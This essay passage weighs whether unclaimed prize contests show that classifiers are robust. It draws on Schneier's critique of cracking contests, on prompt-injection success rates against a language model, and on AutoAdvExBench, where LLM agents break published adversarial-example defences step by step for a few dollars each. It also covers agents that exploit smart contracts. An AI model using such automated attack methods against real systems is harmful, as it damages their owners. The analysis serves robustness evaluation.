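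- Nobody hoards breaks. An attacker who finds one has to submit it before the 90 days are over.

Counting hours of work instead of days meets the first condition. If 20 experts each spend ten hours a week on a model for 13 weeks and find nothing, their 2,600 hours would imply an average of at least 870 hours per break. If only two experts try and they stop after a week, the same calculation gives a minimum of less than seven hours. Ziegler and colleagues knew their total because contractors clocked in and out. An open contest would have to rely on attackers to report their hours accurately.

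### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Security companies treated unclaimed prizes in cracking contests as evidence of security long before anyone applied the idea to classifiers. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, the cryptographer Schneier (1998) argues, for three reasons, that such contests are "a terrible way to demonstrate security".

His first objection is that contest rules are usually unfair. Many companies kept the product's design secret or accepted only one kind of break. In the mid-1980s, the designers of an encryption method called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize for decoding it. Nobody won, although cryptographers went on to break FEAL repeatedly in other ways. The bird-or-bicycle rules largely avoid this problem, because attackers get all the code and may submit any clear picture.

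Schneier also objects that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may all try the same things, so their work may not amount to 1,000 hours of analysis. His much later post, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), supports this with success rates for attacks that hide instructions in material a language model reads. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 20.0% succeeded within 15 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, about 38% would have succeeded within 15 attempts, and about seven attempts would have been enough to reach 20.0%.

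The constant-rate formula has the same weakness. When attackers keep repeating ideas that have already failed, their later hours add less evidence than their earlier ones, so the formula overstates the robustness of a model that survives for a long time.

The third reason is money. Schneier put the time of a competent cryptanalyst at $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize pays for 80 hours, or two weeks. He thought this was too little even to read through the code, and that a prize only started to get interesting at $1 million. Attackers also risk finding nothing or coming second, so with a one-in-four chance of winning, $10,000 pays for only 20 hours.

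According to *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), researchers don't usually regard breaking a single published defence against adversarial examples as a contribution, so papers on attacks tend to break eight or more at once. Later analysis has shown that more than 30 peer-reviewed defences are ineffective. So a defence that nobody has broken may be strong, or researchers may not have thought it worth attacking.

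*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, adds the objection that a successful attacker may do better by staying silent until the product is on sale. This is less of a worry for the birds-and-bicycles contest, since a picture that fools an entry has no obvious value to a thief. Teams with their own models in the contest would also have a reason to break their rivals' models quickly. But an attacker with a trick that works on many models might hold it back until there was more prize money to collect.

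Schneier makes exceptions for contests on problems that researchers already want to solve, such as the RSA challenges on factoring large numbers. He also defends his own company's contest, which offered $10,000 for the best criticism of the Twofish encryption method, whether or not anyone broke it. A contest for classifiers could copy this by paying for the most thorough failed attack. The organisers would then learn what people had tried, which they can't learn from an unclaimed prize.

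### A price on failure

Defenders of prizes can reply that a contest doesn't have to prove a model secure to be informative, because a public prize puts a price on a break. Suppose an attacker expects the work to cost c and has a chance p of winning a prize of X. The attempt is worthwhile if

p · X > c.

If a well-known $100,000 prize for breaking a model remains unclaimed, probably no capable attacker who trusted the organisers expected to break it for much less. The organisers can raise the prize until somebody wins it, and the final amount is a rough estimate of what a break costs. According to another message in the same thread (1998), a company with a product at stake has a great interest in measuring what attackers can currently do.

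The reply is fair, but it changes the claim, because a price of $100,000 means that a break is expensive, not that there are no confident mistakes. That may be enough for a spam filter, where a break earns the attacker less than it costs, but it isn't enough if a break is worth millions or if an error can kill somebody even when there is no attacker. Schneier's objections also still apply to the estimate, because a prize will go unclaimed, however large it is, if few experts hear about it or if they don't trust the company to pay.

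The bird-or-bicycle contest would have paid little for a break and far more for a surviving defence, so a skilled attacker might well have found it more profitable to build a defence. Academic credit for a break could have made up some of the difference.

AI companies now run prize contests on their own models' safeguards.

### Automated attackers

Software agents could make it much easier to measure how much effort an attack takes. An agent is a language model that can run code, read the results and decide what to do next. A tester can run the same agent against every model with the same budget, and the agent has no reason to withhold what it finds. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well agents break published image defences.

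The researchers started with 612,495 research papers from the past ten years and narrowed them down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and came with code. Most of the code wouldn't run, even after a few hours' work. The final collection has 51 working defences from 46 papers. For comparison, the researchers added 24 defences from a course on evaluating robustness. Google researchers had rewritten these 24 to be easy to analyse.

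For each defence, the agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual norm ball. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. The agent has no limit on time or computing power.

The researchers' agent worked through four steps, much as a human expert would. The table shows how far it got with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

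| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and read its scores | 31 |
| Rewrite it so that gradients can pass through it | 22 |
| Fool it with a single step along the gradient | 13 |
| Fool it with many small steps | 11 |

The agents failed most often before they had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Excluding those 16 defences raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 21% to 31%. An old defence can therefore survive an automated attack because its code is hard to run.

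A later version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives results for newer models and for several agents combined.

| Attacker | Research defences broken | Course defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The first version of the paper also gives 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the research defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences, so success on tidy exercises is a poor guide to an attacker's skill on real code.

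These results date from July 2025, and searches found no newer ones. The public attack logs in Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* include no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have probably improved a lot since. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as "a step-change over previous frontier models" at turning software flaws into working attacks. Two of the five authors also worked on AutoAdvExBench. But they were describing their own company's model and attacks on ordinary software, so it is unclear how much better the model would do against image defences.

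### Past survival and cheaper attacks

Automated attackers undermine the assumption that breaks occur at a constant rate. Surviving 90 days of human effort in 2018 would have been evidence of how well a model resisted the attackers of 2018. If agents let the same people work ten times as fast, an upper limit of one break a month becomes one every three days, even though the model hasn't changed.

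The price of an attempt has fallen even further. In the first AutoAdvExBench experiments, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, $3.74 would pay an expert for less than two minutes. Most of these attempts failed, but the cheapest model broke research defences for roughly $3 to $4 each. A defence that had survived because nobody thought it worth an expert's week loses that protection when an attempt costs a few dollars or less.

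Anthropic reports a similar result for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money according to fixed rules. Anyone who can break a contract may be able to take the money it holds. In a simulation, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws and developed attacks worth $3,694. The search with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, so it would have made a small profit.

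An agent's failure to break a defence is harder to interpret than its success, because the benchmark counts a defence as unbroken even if an attack lowers its accuracy from 90% to 50%. The defences averaged only 85.8% on the unaltered images, so many would probably make a confident mistake before any attack. The agents also stayed within the norm ball. If they were run in a contest that allowed any image, organisers would still have to pay people to judge the pictures, and that cost doesn't fall when the attacks get cheaper.
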